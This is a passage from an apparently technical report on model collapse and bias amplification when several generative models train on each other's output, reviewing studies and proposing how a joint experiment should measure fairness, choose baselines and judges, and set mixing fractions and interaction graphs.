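| 0.5 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.18 |

With wholly synthetic data, extra sources reduced the damage by about 2 points out of 88. Comparing one model with five gave a p-value of 0.047 in a one-sided test and 0.068 in a two-sided test, so chance remains a plausible explanation. Xiangyu Wang calls the evidence suggestive, which seems fair. Another experiment in the same paper, using three random seeds, found a rise of 93.5 points in nominally the same single-model condition. The gap between the two single-model results is about three times the apparent benefit of extra sources. Making half the data human cut the damage about fortyfold, and the number of sources then made no detectable difference.

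The paper reports 1,088 runs, counting each fine-tuning of each model in each round as a run. These make up 56 complete ecosystem runs, including 16 all-human controls, with eight replicates per condition. This is still the best replication of any study discussed here.

The main limitation is that the sources were hardly diverse, since all of them started from the same GPT-2 and were trained on the same collection of Wikipedia articles. The experiment is therefore a good test of adding more copies of a model, but not of adding different models. Its near-null result agrees with Hodel and West's finding that a second copy of the same model did not prevent collapse.

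### Reading from a shared pool instead of training

*LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) avoided the expense of repeatedly training several large models by using retrieval-augmented generation, in which each model receives posts from a shared pool before answering. The experiment used chat models of seven or eight billion parameters from Meta (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (France).

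The pool began with 20 posts about cryptocurrencies, of which 7 were positive, 7 neutral and 6 negative. At each of 60 steps, every model read a random half of the pool and wrote 40 one-sentence answers to a question about Bitcoin's future. The researchers added one answer per model to the pool. By the end, the pool held 200 posts, 90% of them synthetic.

The team converted each answer to a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, averaged the 40 lists for each model, and calculated the distances between the averages. They combined these distances into a single figure, which fell from about 20 to about 5. The example answers from the start mention different things, such as a price near $30,000, named companies adopting cryptocurrency, and new stablecoins. By the end, all three models predicted mainstream adoption with "market volatility and security concerns", in almost the same words.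 Each model's 40 answers had also become nearly identical to one another.

This is the clearest example of homogenisation in any of these experiments, but the cause is uncertain. As the synthetic share of the pool grew, so did the number of posts each model read, from 10 at the start to about 100 by the end. Large random samples from one pool resemble each other more than small ones do, so some of the convergence might have occurred even if people had written every post. A second pool, growing at the same rate with human posts, would have tested this, but the team reports no such control.

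They also ran the chat models only once, on a single question. The paper's five replicates come from a simulation that uses simple statistical distributions in place of language models. The differences in that simulation shrank to nearly zero every time, and the team sketches a proof that this must happen. The proof assumes that the pool starts empty, so there is no human material to keep the models from converging.

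Wang, Pang and colleagues treat retrieval as a substitute for fine-tuning that takes less compute. The difference is important for studying bias because a model that has only read biased posts returns to its old behaviour once they are removed, whereas a model trained on them keeps what it learned. The experiment is not strictly a feedback loop as this report uses the term, because the outputs never entered any model's training data.

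### A text model and an image model that train each other

Models of different kinds can also exchange outputs. Gao and Li (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models*, analysed a text model that supplies captions or hashtags and an image model that illustrates them. To make the mathematics tractable, they reduced the text model to a fixed list of texts, each with a probability. Their image model draws points from a separate bell-shaped distribution for each text.

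To update the text model, the two models together generate N captioned images. For each image, the text model calculates how likely each text is to have produced it, then averages these probabilities across images to get its new distribution over texts. The image model then generates its own sample of images and refits the centre and spread of each text's image distribution to them. Neither model receives any human data after the start.

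Gao and Li measure the text model's diversity as the probability that two random draws from it differ. On average, this diversity falls by at most a fraction 1/N per update. If the image model never changes and its pictures for different texts overlap heavily, the decline can be arbitrarily slow. If the image model keeps training, its range of pictures for each text narrows, which makes the texts easier to tell apart and brings the loss of text diversity close to its maximum rate. The loss of text diversity also speeds up the narrowing of the image model's range.

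The damage to the images is uneven. For a text with probability p, when each image is a list of d numbers, the loss of image diversity per update is approximately

*(d + 1) / (8(N + 1)p)*

With d = 7 and N = 999, a text that makes up half the output loses about 0.2% of its image diversity per update, and a text that makes up 2% loses about 5%. After 50 updates, the common text keeps about 90% of its original diversity and the rare one about 8%. If the rare text described a minority group, pictures of that group would become uniform long before pictures of other groups.

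Averages over many runs can hide the text model's collapse, just as they can hide the drift in Wu and colleagues' regressions. When the image model stays fixed and its pictures differ between texts, the text model almost always ends up producing a single text, but each text's average share over many runs stays where it began. For example, if "male midwife" starts at 2%, it becomes the only text in about 2% of runs and disappears from the rest, while its average share stays at 2%.

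Outside material can prevent this collapse. Gao and Li prove that text diversity stays above a positive minimum if new texts keep arriving at random, and that a similar result holds for images when users keep adding their own. But the guaranteed minimum for texts can be low. For example, if a new text arrives in one round out of ten and takes 5% of the probability, and N is 100, the minimum is about 0.09, which would still allow one text to make up about 95% of the output.

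The main limitation of these theorems is that their models are distributions with a few adjustable parameters. The theorems show that two models can speed up each other's collapse, but not how fast this would happen in real text and image generators. Xie and Hu list a 2025 study of a similar loop between a captioning model and an image generator, where a loss of rare content in either model spread to the other and grew.

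### Why the results seem to conflict

| | Vu and colleagues | Hodel and West | Xiangyu Wang | Wang, Pang and colleagues | Gao and Li |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators | 3 OPT-350m | 1 to 16 OPT-125m or GPT-2 | 1, 3 or 5 GPT-2 | 3 different chat models | 1 text and 1 image model, both simplified |
| Human data | 3 question sets and BookCorpus | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 | 20 posts | None after the start |
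| Graph | All to all, equal shares | All to all, equal shares | All to all, equal shares | Shared pool, read but not trained on | Each trains on output that the pair produces |
| Mixing fraction | 0, 0.5 or 1 | 1, or 0.9 in a variant | 0.5 or 1 | None; synthetic share of the pool rises to 0.9 | 1, or less with outside material |
| Rounds | 15 | 10, or 20 in an extension | 7 after human training | 60 | Any number |
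| Replicates | 1 | 1, but 4 for a lone OPT-125m | 8 | 1 | Theorems about averages |
| Outcome measure | Loss on each task | Perplexity | Perplexity | Distance between answers | Diversity of texts and images |
| Result | Gains on unfamiliar tasks, similar scores | Best number of models rises with rounds | Small gain at 1, none at 0.5 | Answers converge | Each model speeds up the other's collapse |
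| Main confound | New subjects arrive with the new sources | Each model's data shrinks | Sources are nearly identical | Models read more posts over time | Simplified models |

The findings disagree partly because the experiments measure different outcomes. Learning mathematics from another model makes a model better at mathematics and also more like its teacher. In the same ecosystem, a researcher who measures loss will therefore report an improvement, while one who measures the distance between answers will report homogenisation, and they can both be correct.

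The experiments also used different baselines to judge the effect of exchanging text between models. Vu and colleagues used models that had never been trained on the subject, which favors exchange. Hodel and West used a single model trained on its own output and given all the data rather than a share of it. Gao and Li varied whether the partner model trained or stayed fixed. The Bitcoin experiment compared the models' answers only with their own earlier ones.

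In the three experiments that trained language models, the gain probably depended most on what the models could learn from each other. It was large when the models had different subjects, moderate when they had different parts of one encyclopedia, and close to zero when they were copies with the same material. This ordering fits the linear theory, in which a model gains from another's output only where its own data are lacking. This explanation is a hypothesis, though, because the experiments differ in many other ways. For example, Hodel and West continued training the same models from round to round, while Xiangyu Wang went back to the original GPT-2 each time. Roe and colleagues found that restarting in this way mostly removed the amplification of planted traits.

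The share of human data could explain another apparent conflict. Hodel and West still found a benefit from using more models when 10% of the data was human text, but Xiangyu Wang found none at 50%. These results could both hold if enough human text repairs the damage that other models' output would otherwise repair. Nobody has yet run the same ecosystem with 10%, 30% and 50% human text.

### Outcomes that nobody measured

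None of these five studies measured a disparity between groups of people. Vu and colleagues warn that models which settle on the same viewpoints could spread bias widely, but did not test this. The Bitcoin experiment began with a known balance of positive, neutral and negative posts, so the team could easily have tracked a slant in the answers, but they tracked only similarity.

Loss and perplexity can hide a disparity between groups because they average over a whole test set. If 5% of a test set concerns women in engineering, and a model's loss rises by 0.4 on that part and falls by 0.03 on the rest, the overall loss falls slightly and the model appears to have improved.

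As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that tracks a social bias through several generators training on each other's output. The closest recent work is a single-model study of biographies by Proskurina and colleagues. Xie and Hu warn that text and image models can amplify bias when they supervise each other, but the captioning study they list is about the loss of rare content.

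The experiments have other gaps that matter for bias. None of the language model studies compared the wording or content of different models' outputs after the models had trained on each other's text, so the evidence that training homogenises models comes from their similar scores. In all of these studies, every model drew equally on every other, so the effect of varying the interaction graph is untested for language models. No experiment gave one generator a known bias and tracked its spread to the others and back.

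## Choose the bias to follow and the measures for it

No published multi-model experiment has tracked a disparity between groups, so a joint evaluation can't borrow its measures from an earlier one. The participants have to decide which groups to compare, what task the models will perform, what baseline to use, and whether to measure the generators separately or together. Studies of single models are the best guide to these choices, partly because their measures have sometimes given opposite results.

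### The groups and the task

An experiment can compare only groups that are labeled in its held-out human data, and it needs enough people in each. Proskurina and colleagues took their biographies from *Bias in Bios*, a public collection that labels each person as male or female. Their test set has about 19,600 biographies, but about 93% of the dietitians in it are women, so any claim about male dietitians rests on few people. Dividing the sample by race or age as well would make the groups even smaller.

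With more than two groups, the participants also need a rule for combining the differences. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used both the average difference over all pairs of groups and the largest one. If a model recognises 90% of the members of each of three groups and 60% of a fourth, the average difference is 15 percentage points and the largest is 30. Adding a fifth group at 90% would lower the average, even though the fourth would still be at 60%.

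Proskurina and colleagues tested whether a model could recognise a person's profession. But the three companies in the biography example exchange written text, and a model that correctly recognises female surgeons may still leave out their qualifications when it writes about them. A joint experiment probably needs a writing task too, with prompts that differ only in the person's gender. There is no obvious standard measure for this. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists fairness measures for tables of data in its overview, but none for text.

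### Calculating the equal-opportunity gap

The *equal-opportunity gap* compares how often a model gives the right answer for members of two groups when the right answer is the same for all of them. For each profession, Proskurina and colleagues calculate

*gap = % of men in the profession recognised − % of women in the profession recognised*

For example, a held-out set might contain 200 biographies of nurses, 160 of them women and 40 men. If the model chooses "nurse" over "physician" for 144 of the women (90%) and 30 of the men (75%), the gap is −15 points. The minus sign means that the model recognises women as nurses more readily than men.

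If the gap for surgeons is +5, the plain average of the two professions is −5, which hides most of the problem with nurses. Squaring the gaps, averaging the squares and taking the square root avoids this cancellation and gives a score of 11.2. (Proskurina and colleagues describe their score as the average of the squares in one place and as its square root in another. Their published figures match the square root.)

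Chance differences inflate this score when groups are small. With only 40 men, a single biography moves the nurses' gap by 2.5 points, and the standard error of the gap is about 7 points. Squaring turns chance differences in either direction into positive numbers, so a model that treated men and women identically would still score about 6 if every profession had groups of this size. A score of zero is therefore not a realistic target, and laboratories with test sets of different sizes can't compare their scores directly.

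*Demographic parity*, another fairness measure, compares how often each group receives a favourable answer, whether or not it is correct. *Equalised odds* compares how often each group receives correct favourable answers and how often it receives mistaken ones. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, rebalanced the training data of a chain of image classifiers and found that demographic parity kept improving while equalised odds began to worsen. If the participants choose their main measure after seeing the results, they can report whichever trend they prefer.

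### What counts as the starting point

Researchers can measure growth in a bias relative to the human data, the starting model or parity (no difference between groups). The choice of baseline can affect whether the bias appears to have grown at all.

Taori and Hashimoto's *Data Feedback Loops* used the human data as its baseline. In one experiment, GPT-2 completed sentences from the web, some of them toxic, and a separate classifier marked 23% of the human completions and 14.5% of the first model's as toxic. When later models always searched for the most probable wording, the figure fell to 11.5%. The deviation from the human data grew from 8.5 to 11.5 percentage points, yet most people would call the change an improvement.

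The same problem affects a finding by Wang and colleagues. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on centrist articles, then kept 10% of the real articles in every round, which is a remedy for collapse, and found that this failed to stop bias. The share of its output that their classifier labelled centrist rose from 72.9% to 88.2% over ten generations. This is bias amplification relative to the first fine-tuned model, but all the training articles came from centrist outlets, so GPT-2 was becoming more like its human data.

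Using the human data as the baseline does allow a prediction. Suppose that every training run reproduces the bias of its training data to within δ, and that each round adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the latest model. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the average bias then never departs from the human level by more than

*δ × (m + k) / m*

They tested this on a model that labels the people in photographs. For activities that the data associate with women, such as cooking, 70% of the human labels were "female", but the first model chose that label 90% of the time, so δ is at least 20 points. When the model supplies four in five new labels, the limit is 100 points, which excludes no possible result. After 16 rounds, the model chose "female" 97% of the time. The limit was more useful for an image classifier whose first version was nearly faithful. Its bias towards the most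 common class grew by only 0.8 points over about 90 rounds, while its accuracy improved.

For activities associated with men, the photograph model's labels shifted towards men. A single average over all activities could have shown almost no change.

A joint experiment can publish the raw values for the human data, the starting models and every round, so that readers can use any baseline. It also needs a control trained repeatedly on human data, because further training can change a bias even without synthetic text.

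### Each generator, the shared pool or the whole ecosystem

Measuring each generator separately shows which ones have changed, but their next versions are trained on the pooled text, which can have a bias that no single generator has.

Suppose company A writes 80 biographies of men and 20 of women, and mentions qualifications in 90% of each. Company B writes 20 of men and 80 of women, and mentions qualifications in 50% of each. Neither company treats men and women differently. In the combined pool, however, 82% of the men's biographies mention qualifications and only 58% of the women's do, so a model trained on the pool would be exposed to a 24-point gap. The gap also depends on how much each company publishes, so a prolific generator can dominate it.

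The ecosystem's average bias can stay the same while bias moves from one generator to another, as happened with A and B in the earlier worked example. Reporting the worst generator's bias and the spread across generators alongside the average would reveal this. *Data Feedback Loops* named the effect of one system's bias on another as an open problem in 2023, and it remains open.

### What a single score hides

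In the seeded run by Proskurina and colleagues, each synthetic biography began with 30 tokens of human text. Two professions accounted for most of the rise in the gap score. The gap for attorneys grew from 20.5 to 49.0 points in men's favour, and the gap for nurses grew from 8.8 to 42.8 points in women's favour. Without those two professions, the score would have risen from about 13.0 to only 15.6, instead of 19.4.

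In the few-shot run, the overall score ended close to where it began, but many of the individual professions did not.

| Profession | Gap after training on human biographies | Few-shot, round 2 | Few-shot, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | 20.50 | 43.81 | 0.20 |
| Interior designer | −30.07 | −25.44 | −7.35 |
| Nurse | −8.75 | −30.30 | −28.72 |
| Teacher | −0.75 | −7.63 | −25.44 |
| Personal trainer | 4.94 | 30.86 | 31.87 |
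| Score over all 28 professions | 13.18 | 18.82 | 13.45 |

Some gaps may have closed only because a model overuses one answer. A model that answers "attorney" every time recognises all male and female attorneys, so its gap for attorneys is zero. Publishing the recognition rate for each group, as well as the difference, would expose this.

Measures based on probability can miss a change in bias. Proskurina and colleagues also compared how well the model predicted the text of men's and women's biographies. For nurses, this difference rose only from 0.079 to 0.083 during the seeded run, while the recognition gap grew almost fivefold.

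Gaps for single professions are also too noisy to interpret from one run. In a separate seeded run that restarted from the same model every round, the gap for nurses was −8 in round 3, −49 in round 4 and −12 in round 5. A lasting change in bias is unlikely to disappear after one round, so the larger gap in round 4 was probably due to chance.

### Does unfairness come before collapse?

Proskurina and colleagues argue that fairness deteriorates before the usual signs of model collapse appear. If so, a bias measure could serve as an early warning. Part of their evidence is that perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55 during the seeded run as the gap widened. But they calculated perplexity on each round's own training data, so the fall shows only that each round's text was easier for its model to predict. In the political experiment, Wang and colleagues found that perplexity fell even as GPT-2's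 articles became repetitive and finally incoherent. Perplexity on held-out human text would have been a fairer test.

Their other quality measure, MMLU, fell by about ten points in the seeded run, but it also fell when the team trained the model repeatedly on the original human biographies. The table below lines up the runs by how many times the model had trained on biographies, with the gap score first and MMLU second.

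| Times trained | Human text only | Seeded | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.18 / 42.14 | 13.18 / 42.14 | 13.18 / 42.14 |
| 2 | 12.57 / 40.31 | 15.84 / 41.97 | 16.36 / 40.55 |
| 3 | 11.31 / 38.19 | 15.37 / 39.54 | 18.82 / 38.80 |
| 4 | 12.44 / 36.29 | 15.90 / 35.54 | 15.64 / 29.23 |
| 5 | 12.57 / 34.57 | 20.37 / 33.82 | 13.93 / 26.85 |

This comparison supports the claim better than the perplexity figures. By the third training, the few-shot model scored 7.5 points above the control on the gap measure and slightly above it on MMLU. In the seeded run, the MMLU score stayed close to the control's throughout, so most of the drop in MMLU probably came from repeated training on biographies and not from synthetic text.

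The evidence is still limited because there is only one run of each kind, and in the runs that restarted every round, the overall score could move by 3 or 4 points between rounds. MMLU is also a poor test for early collapse, which begins with the loss of rare content. For example, a model could stop producing examples of male midwives without any drop in its MMLU score. For now, early unfairness is a plausible hypothesis that a joint experiment could test by also tracking rare content.

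Wang and colleagues looked for separate mechanisms behind bias and collapse in GPT-2. Changes in 3,243 of its 9,216 neurons correlated with changes in political bias, and changes in 1,033 correlated with changes in text quality. Only 389 neurons were in both sets, which they take as a sign that the mechanisms are distinct. But about 364 would be in both by chance if the sets were unrelated. The overlap is therefore little evidence of a shared mechanism, but it does not show that bias and collapse have separate ones.

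They also showed in a simulation that bias can grow without sampling error, the main driver of collapse. In each round, they gave more weight to examples that had a high probability under the previous model, and the distribution drifted towards the original bias even with 100,000 samples per round. Without the weighting, it did not drift. This shows that bias can in principle grow without collapse, though the simulation has the amplification built in.

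### Bias that moves towards a model's own level

In other experiments, bias fell as well as rose. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, gave the language model Gemma-2-2b-it 50 short instructions, such as a request to describe a nurse's responsibilities. The model wrote five new instructions from each, then five from each of those, and so on for three generations. They started from low, medium and high levels of gender bias.

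| Starting level | Embedding measure, start → end | Word-pattern measure, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.080 → 0.109 | 0.200 → 0.342 |
| Medium | 0.180 → 0.134 | 0.467 → 0.579 |
| High | 0.273 → 0.203 | 0.542 → 0.535 |

The embedding measure is the share of texts that are much closer in meaning to one gender's typical instructions than to the other's. On this measure, low starting bias rose and higher starting bias fell, and Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that the model has its own level of bias, between about 0.11 and 0.13. The word-pattern measure counts stereotyped pairings of pronouns and jobs. When the starting bias was medium, this measure rose while the embedding measure fell. A third measure, based on a classifier trained on the texts, was lowest when the starting bias was highest.

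The evidence for a fixed level is weaker than the pattern suggests. The run that started high was still at 0.203 after three generations, and a starting score of 0.080 is four texts out of 50. The model also never trained on its own output, so its tendencies could not change, and new text would naturally come to reflect them.

The pattern still matters for a joint experiment, because B will seem to amplify A's bias if B's own level is higher than the bias in A's text, and to correct it if B's own level is lower. Starting some runs below the generators' own levels and others above them would help distinguish drift towards those levels from growth without limit.

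The direction can also depend on the model under test. Zhang, Liang and colleagues repeatedly added generated images to the training data of several image classifiers. On one set of small photographs, classifiers trained from scratch became more even across subgroups over ten generations, although the accuracy of one fell by up to 20%. More of the classifiers already trained on other images became less even.

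### Held-out data and frozen classifiers

Drift can only be measured against a standard that stays fixed. Wyllie and colleagues showed this with chains of image classifiers, each trained on its predecessor's labels. Every classifier looked almost perfectly accurate and fair when scored against those labels. But on held-out data with the original labels, accuracy on two sets of coloured digits fell by 10 to 15% over 40 generations, and unfairness grew.

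A joint experiment needs the same held-out human data in every round and laboratory. *Bias in Bios* has been public since 2019, so developers may already have trained their generators on it. Newly collected biographies, kept private until the runs end, would be safer.

To score generated text, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier once, on human articles that GPT-2 never saw, and used it unchanged for every generation. It scored 0.92 out of 1 on human test articles (macro F1, which averages performance over the three political labels). Freezing the classifier prevents it from learning the generators' bias, but it may still be inaccurate on text unlike its training articles.

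Wyllie and colleagues ran into this problem when one chain of image generators collapsed into producing shapes resembling an 8. Their fixed classifier had to label every image as either a low digit or a high one, and it labelled these as high digits, the favoured class in the experiment. The collapse then registered as a change in the balance between classes. A label for unreadable output would have distinguished the collapse from such a change.

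People can check for such failures by labelling a random sample of texts from every round without knowing which generator or round each text came from. Human labels are noisy too. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two language researchers comparing chatbot answers agreed on only two-thirds of 400 items. More than one person needs to label each text, and the participants should publish the rate of agreement.

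### Judges related to the generators

Because human labelling is slow, many researchers use a language model as a judge. The judge may favour text from its own *family*, the line of models made by the same developer. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) choose between pairs of answers written by other models from these families, so no judge assessed its own text.

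They show that comparing how often a judge prefers its own family's answers with how often it prefers other families' answers is misleading, because the answers differ in quality. The Yi judge preferred Yi's answers in 49.7% of comparisons and other families' answers in 50.1% on average, so it looks impartial. But Yi's answers were weaker. The other three judges preferred them only 42.1% of the time, 7.6 points less than the Yi judge did. The Qwen judge looks biased by 16 points on the first calculation, but Qwen's answers were popular with every judge, and the Qwen judge favored them by only 7.6 points more than the other judges did. Across the four families, this advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and taking human verdicts into account did not reduce it.

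Other evidence that judges favour their own model family is mixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges of medical answers ranked their own family's answers 1.27 positions higher out of eight than other judges did, though this figure includes judges ranking their own answers. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly more lenient towards their own families. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges favoured their families but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant preference in any of three families. Because the preference varies with the judge and the task, a correction borrowed from another study would be unreliable.

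In a feedback loop, it is safer to exclude every judge related to any generator in the ecosystem. *CoEval* (2026) drops only judges from the same family as the model under test, which is too weak a rule here. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges also favour models trained on a related model's output, so once model A has trained on model B's text, a judge from B's family may favour A. After a few rounds in a well-connected ecosystem, a judge related to any one generator could favour all of them, and this bias could grow as the text spreads.

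Even an unrelated judge's scores might drift. Awuni and colleagues found that judges tend to favour text they find predictable, which accounted statistically for 61% of the family preference. If generators' text becomes more predictable over the rounds, its scores could rise for that reason alone. Judges from different families may also share errors, so their agreement can't replace the human checks. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the judges changed their verdict 55% of the time, so each pair needs judging in both orders.

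### Warning signals at equal false-alarm rates

Any measure can seem to give early warning of trouble if its alarm threshold is low enough, so a fair comparison sets every measure to raise false alarms equally often. In *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, Mullett (2026) tested detectors on two financial shocks and a simulated film recommender, and required each detector to raise an alarm in 3% to 7% of the control cases, where nothing went wrong.

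None of the detectors met the requirement, including Mullett's own, which never raised an alarm at its chosen setting. One standard detector raised alarms more often in calm market periods (14 of 38) than in periods that preceded trouble (4 of 16). The detector that came closest on the recommender raised alarms in 1.4% of controls but only 11% of real cases, which was too few. Mullett left similar tests on models trained in a loop for later work.

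The biography experiments show why controls matter. An alarm triggered by a five-point drop in MMLU would have gone off in the human-only control run, where MMLU fell by more than seven points. An alarm triggered by a gap score of 15 would have gone off in the first round of both synthetic runs in the table, but not in the control run. But a good threshold is easy to pick after seeing the results, and a single control run can't establish a false-alarm rate. The participants would have to set thresholds on one group of control ecosystems and test them on new runs.

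That takes many controls. With fewer than 15, the observed false alarm rate cannot fall between 3% and 7%. With 15, one false alarm gives 6.7%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 32%. Few laboratories could run enough control ecosystems on their own to narrow that range, but several could pool theirs if they had all used the same measures.

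## Fix who trains on whose data, how much and when

Two laboratories can measure the same gap on the same held-out biographies and still get different results because they moved text between their generators differently. The result can depend on which generators' output each one trains on, how much human text each one gets, what happens to old data, which generator updates first and which texts are kept for training. A joint experiment has to vary these factors one at a time.

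### The interaction graph

The graph of who trains on whose data determines which generators a bias can reach and how many rounds it takes to reach them. Four arrangements are worth comparing: isolated generators that train only on their own output, a ring in which each generator trains on one neighbour's output, a shared pool that supplies all generators equally, and a single dominant generator that supplies all the synthetic data.

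Suppose A's and B's human data treat men and women alike, while C's has a qualifications gap of 0.6. With a mixing fraction of 0.5 and no errors, the retraining rule of Wei and colleagues gives these gaps at equilibrium:

| Graph | A | B | C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Ring (A learns from C, B from A, C from B) | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Shared pool | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
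| C supplies everyone | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A supplies everyone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

A dominant source can double or halve the mean, depending on which generator dominates, so each generator should be tested in that position. The ring needs more rounds than the other graphs because C's bias reaches A in round 1 but B only in round 2. In a one-round experiment, B would appear unaffected.

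If the laboratories let their generators scrape a common folder, the generator with the most output becomes the dominant source, and an apparent rise in bias may reflect only the amount of that output. Access to human data also has to be equal across the graphs. Otherwise, the comparison may mostly show the collapse that Wu and colleagues found in generators cut off from human data.

### The mixing fraction

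A higher mixing fraction strengthens every arrow in the graph and reduces the influence of each generator's human data. Sensible settings to compare are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with 0 as the control and 1 as a stress test.

Work on single models suggests that removing the last few per cent of human text does the most damage. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, fine-tuned a GPT model with 125 million parameters for 50 rounds on blocks of Wikipedia text. With no human text, the variety of its phrases fell almost to zero and its perplexity on held-out text steadily worsened. With 10% human text, variety held up and perplexity kept improving. They did not test shares between 10% and 100% or measure social bias.

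*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result that seems to conflict with this, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. The two findings can both be true, because the theoretical result concerns ever larger training sets whose synthetic part never gets better, whereas in a loop a new model generates each round's synthetic text.

Laboratories also need to agree on the unit for measuring the share of synthetic data. If synthetic biographies are half as long as human ones, a training set split evenly by document is one-third synthetic by word.

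### Old data

The 2024 debate about replacing or accumulating data has a simple mathematical core, which Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, set out for a model that repeatedly fits a bell curve to *n* samples. Under replace, the curve's spread shrinks to zero. Its expected squared distance from the original still grows without limit because, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, the centre of the curve wanders. Under accumulate, Kazdan and colleagues proved that the expected variance settles at this fraction of the original:

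*sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)*

That is 84% with 10 samples per round and 98% with 100. Schaeffer and colleagues consider it unrealistic for developers to delete all their old data, so the replace setting is best treated as a worst case.

Accumulation has a drawback when the first model is biased and later human data is not. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, calculated how fast the initial error fades. If each training set contains only fresh human text and the latest model's output, with a synthetic share of λ, the error after *t* rounds is λ^t times the original. If the developer keeps everything and adds *r* human and *g* synthetic documents per round, each round removes only a fraction *r*/*N* of the remaining error, where *N* is the size of the enlarged pool. Over many rounds, the error then shrinks in proportion to

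*t^(−r/(r + g))*

Suppose a developer trains on a pool that starts with 30,000 biased biographies and gains 15,000 unbiased human ones and 15,000 synthetic ones each round. After ten rounds, 34% of the initial bias remains, compared with 0.1% if the developer trains only on each round's new text. Even after 100 rounds, the accumulated pool keeps 11%. Two laboratories using the same generator and the same new text could therefore disagree about whether a bias persists or vanishes.

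Hardt's calculation assumes perfect training on unlimited data. Under that assumption, accumulate-and-subsample behaves like plain accumulate, because a random sample has the same composition as the pool. With finite samples, subsampling brings back some of the sampling error that accumulation suppresses.

### Fresh human data

If ten per cent of the training data is human text, that text can be the same documents every round or new ones. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) describes earlier experiments that compared wholly synthetic training, synthetic data added to a fixed human set, and fresh human data in every round. Only fresh data prevented degradation. *ForTIFAI* (2025) uses a design closer to the web, adding new human data each round while the human share of the growing pool falls. But this changes the amount, freshness and share of human data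 together, so we can't tell which of them matters.

A joint experiment could keep the share constant and compare three supplies of human text: the same documents each round, new documents from the same source, and new documents from a source whose bias is gradually decreasing. The decreasing-bias condition would test the most relevant guarantee available. Wang, Niu and Li studied a single generator that accumulates all its data, and proved that its distance from the target distribution after *t* rounds is at most proportional to

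*t^(−min(p, q, α))*

apart from a logarithmic factor in borderline cases. Here α is the human share of each round's new data, *p* is the rate at which the model's error falls as a clean training set grows, and *q* is the rate at which the bias in new human data fades. The smallest of the three sets the pace. If *p* and *q* are 0.5 and α is 0.25, halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds. If *q* is only 0.1, it takes 1,024 times as many, and collecting more human text of the same kind won't help. If the bias in the human data never fades, the generator converges to the biased distribution.

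This guarantee concerns the long run. With an exponent of 0.1, the bound falls by only about 21% between rounds 1 and 10, and most experiments run no longer than that. The proof also does not directly cover cross-entropy, the usual training objective for language models. In the experiment with Wikipedia text, each training set held only new human text and the latest synthetic text. Wang, Niu and Li carried the model's weights forward as a substitute for accumulating data, but a model can forget old text that an accumulated pool would keep.

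A further problem with new human text, which they acknowledge, is that people increasingly write with AI. A laboratory that collects biographies in 2026 and labels them all as human may have a higher mixing fraction than it reports.

### Sharing 12,000 documents

Adding generators changes either the amount of text per generator or the total across the ecosystem. Suppose a laboratory has 12,000 documents for each round and wants to compare one, three and six generators.

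| Design | 1 generator | 3 generators | 6 generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total | 12,000 | 4,000 each | 2,000 each |
| Fixed amount each, different documents | 2,000 | 2,000 each (6,000 in all) | 2,000 each (12,000 in all) |
| Fixed amount each, same documents | 2,000 | the same 2,000 for all | the same 2,000 for all |

With a fixed total, the laboratory can measure whether one generator or a group of six ends up less biased when trained on the same amount of text. It can't tell why they differ, because each generator's training set shrinks as the group grows, as it did in Hodel and West's experiment. If one document in 1,000 describes a male midwife, a training set of 12,000 documents will almost certainly include one. A set of 2,000 has a 14% chance of including none, and the chance that at least one of six such sets includes none is 58%. The laboratory could easily mistake this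 loss for an effect of the generators' interaction.

Giving every generator 2,000 different documents removes that problem, but six generators then have six times as much distinct text as one, so an improvement might come from the extra text. Giving them all the same 2,000 documents holds both the text per generator and the total distinct text constant, which shows whether the number of generators matters by itself. However, it can't show what generators with different data learn from each other, which is the main reason to expect an effect.

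To measure the exchange, the laboratory should give each of six generators a different set of 2,000 documents and run them once linked and once isolated. This takes less work than it seems, because the linked group already appears in two rows of the table and each isolated generator also serves as another run of the one-generator condition with 2,000 documents.

The number of training steps also needs a rule. One pass through 12,000 documents takes six times as many steps as one pass through 2,000. If the laboratory instead gives every generator the larger number of steps, those with 2,000 documents train on each one six times and may memorise it.

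### Who updates first

Zhang and colleagues distinguish simultaneous updates, in which both models train on each other's previous version, from staggered ones, in which the second model trains on the first one's new version. The order affects early results. In the earlier example, where A's human data has a gap of 0 and B's has a gap of 0.6, a mixing fraction of 0.5 gives these gaps:

| Timing | A after one round | B after one round | A and B at equilibrium |
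|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 and 0.40 |
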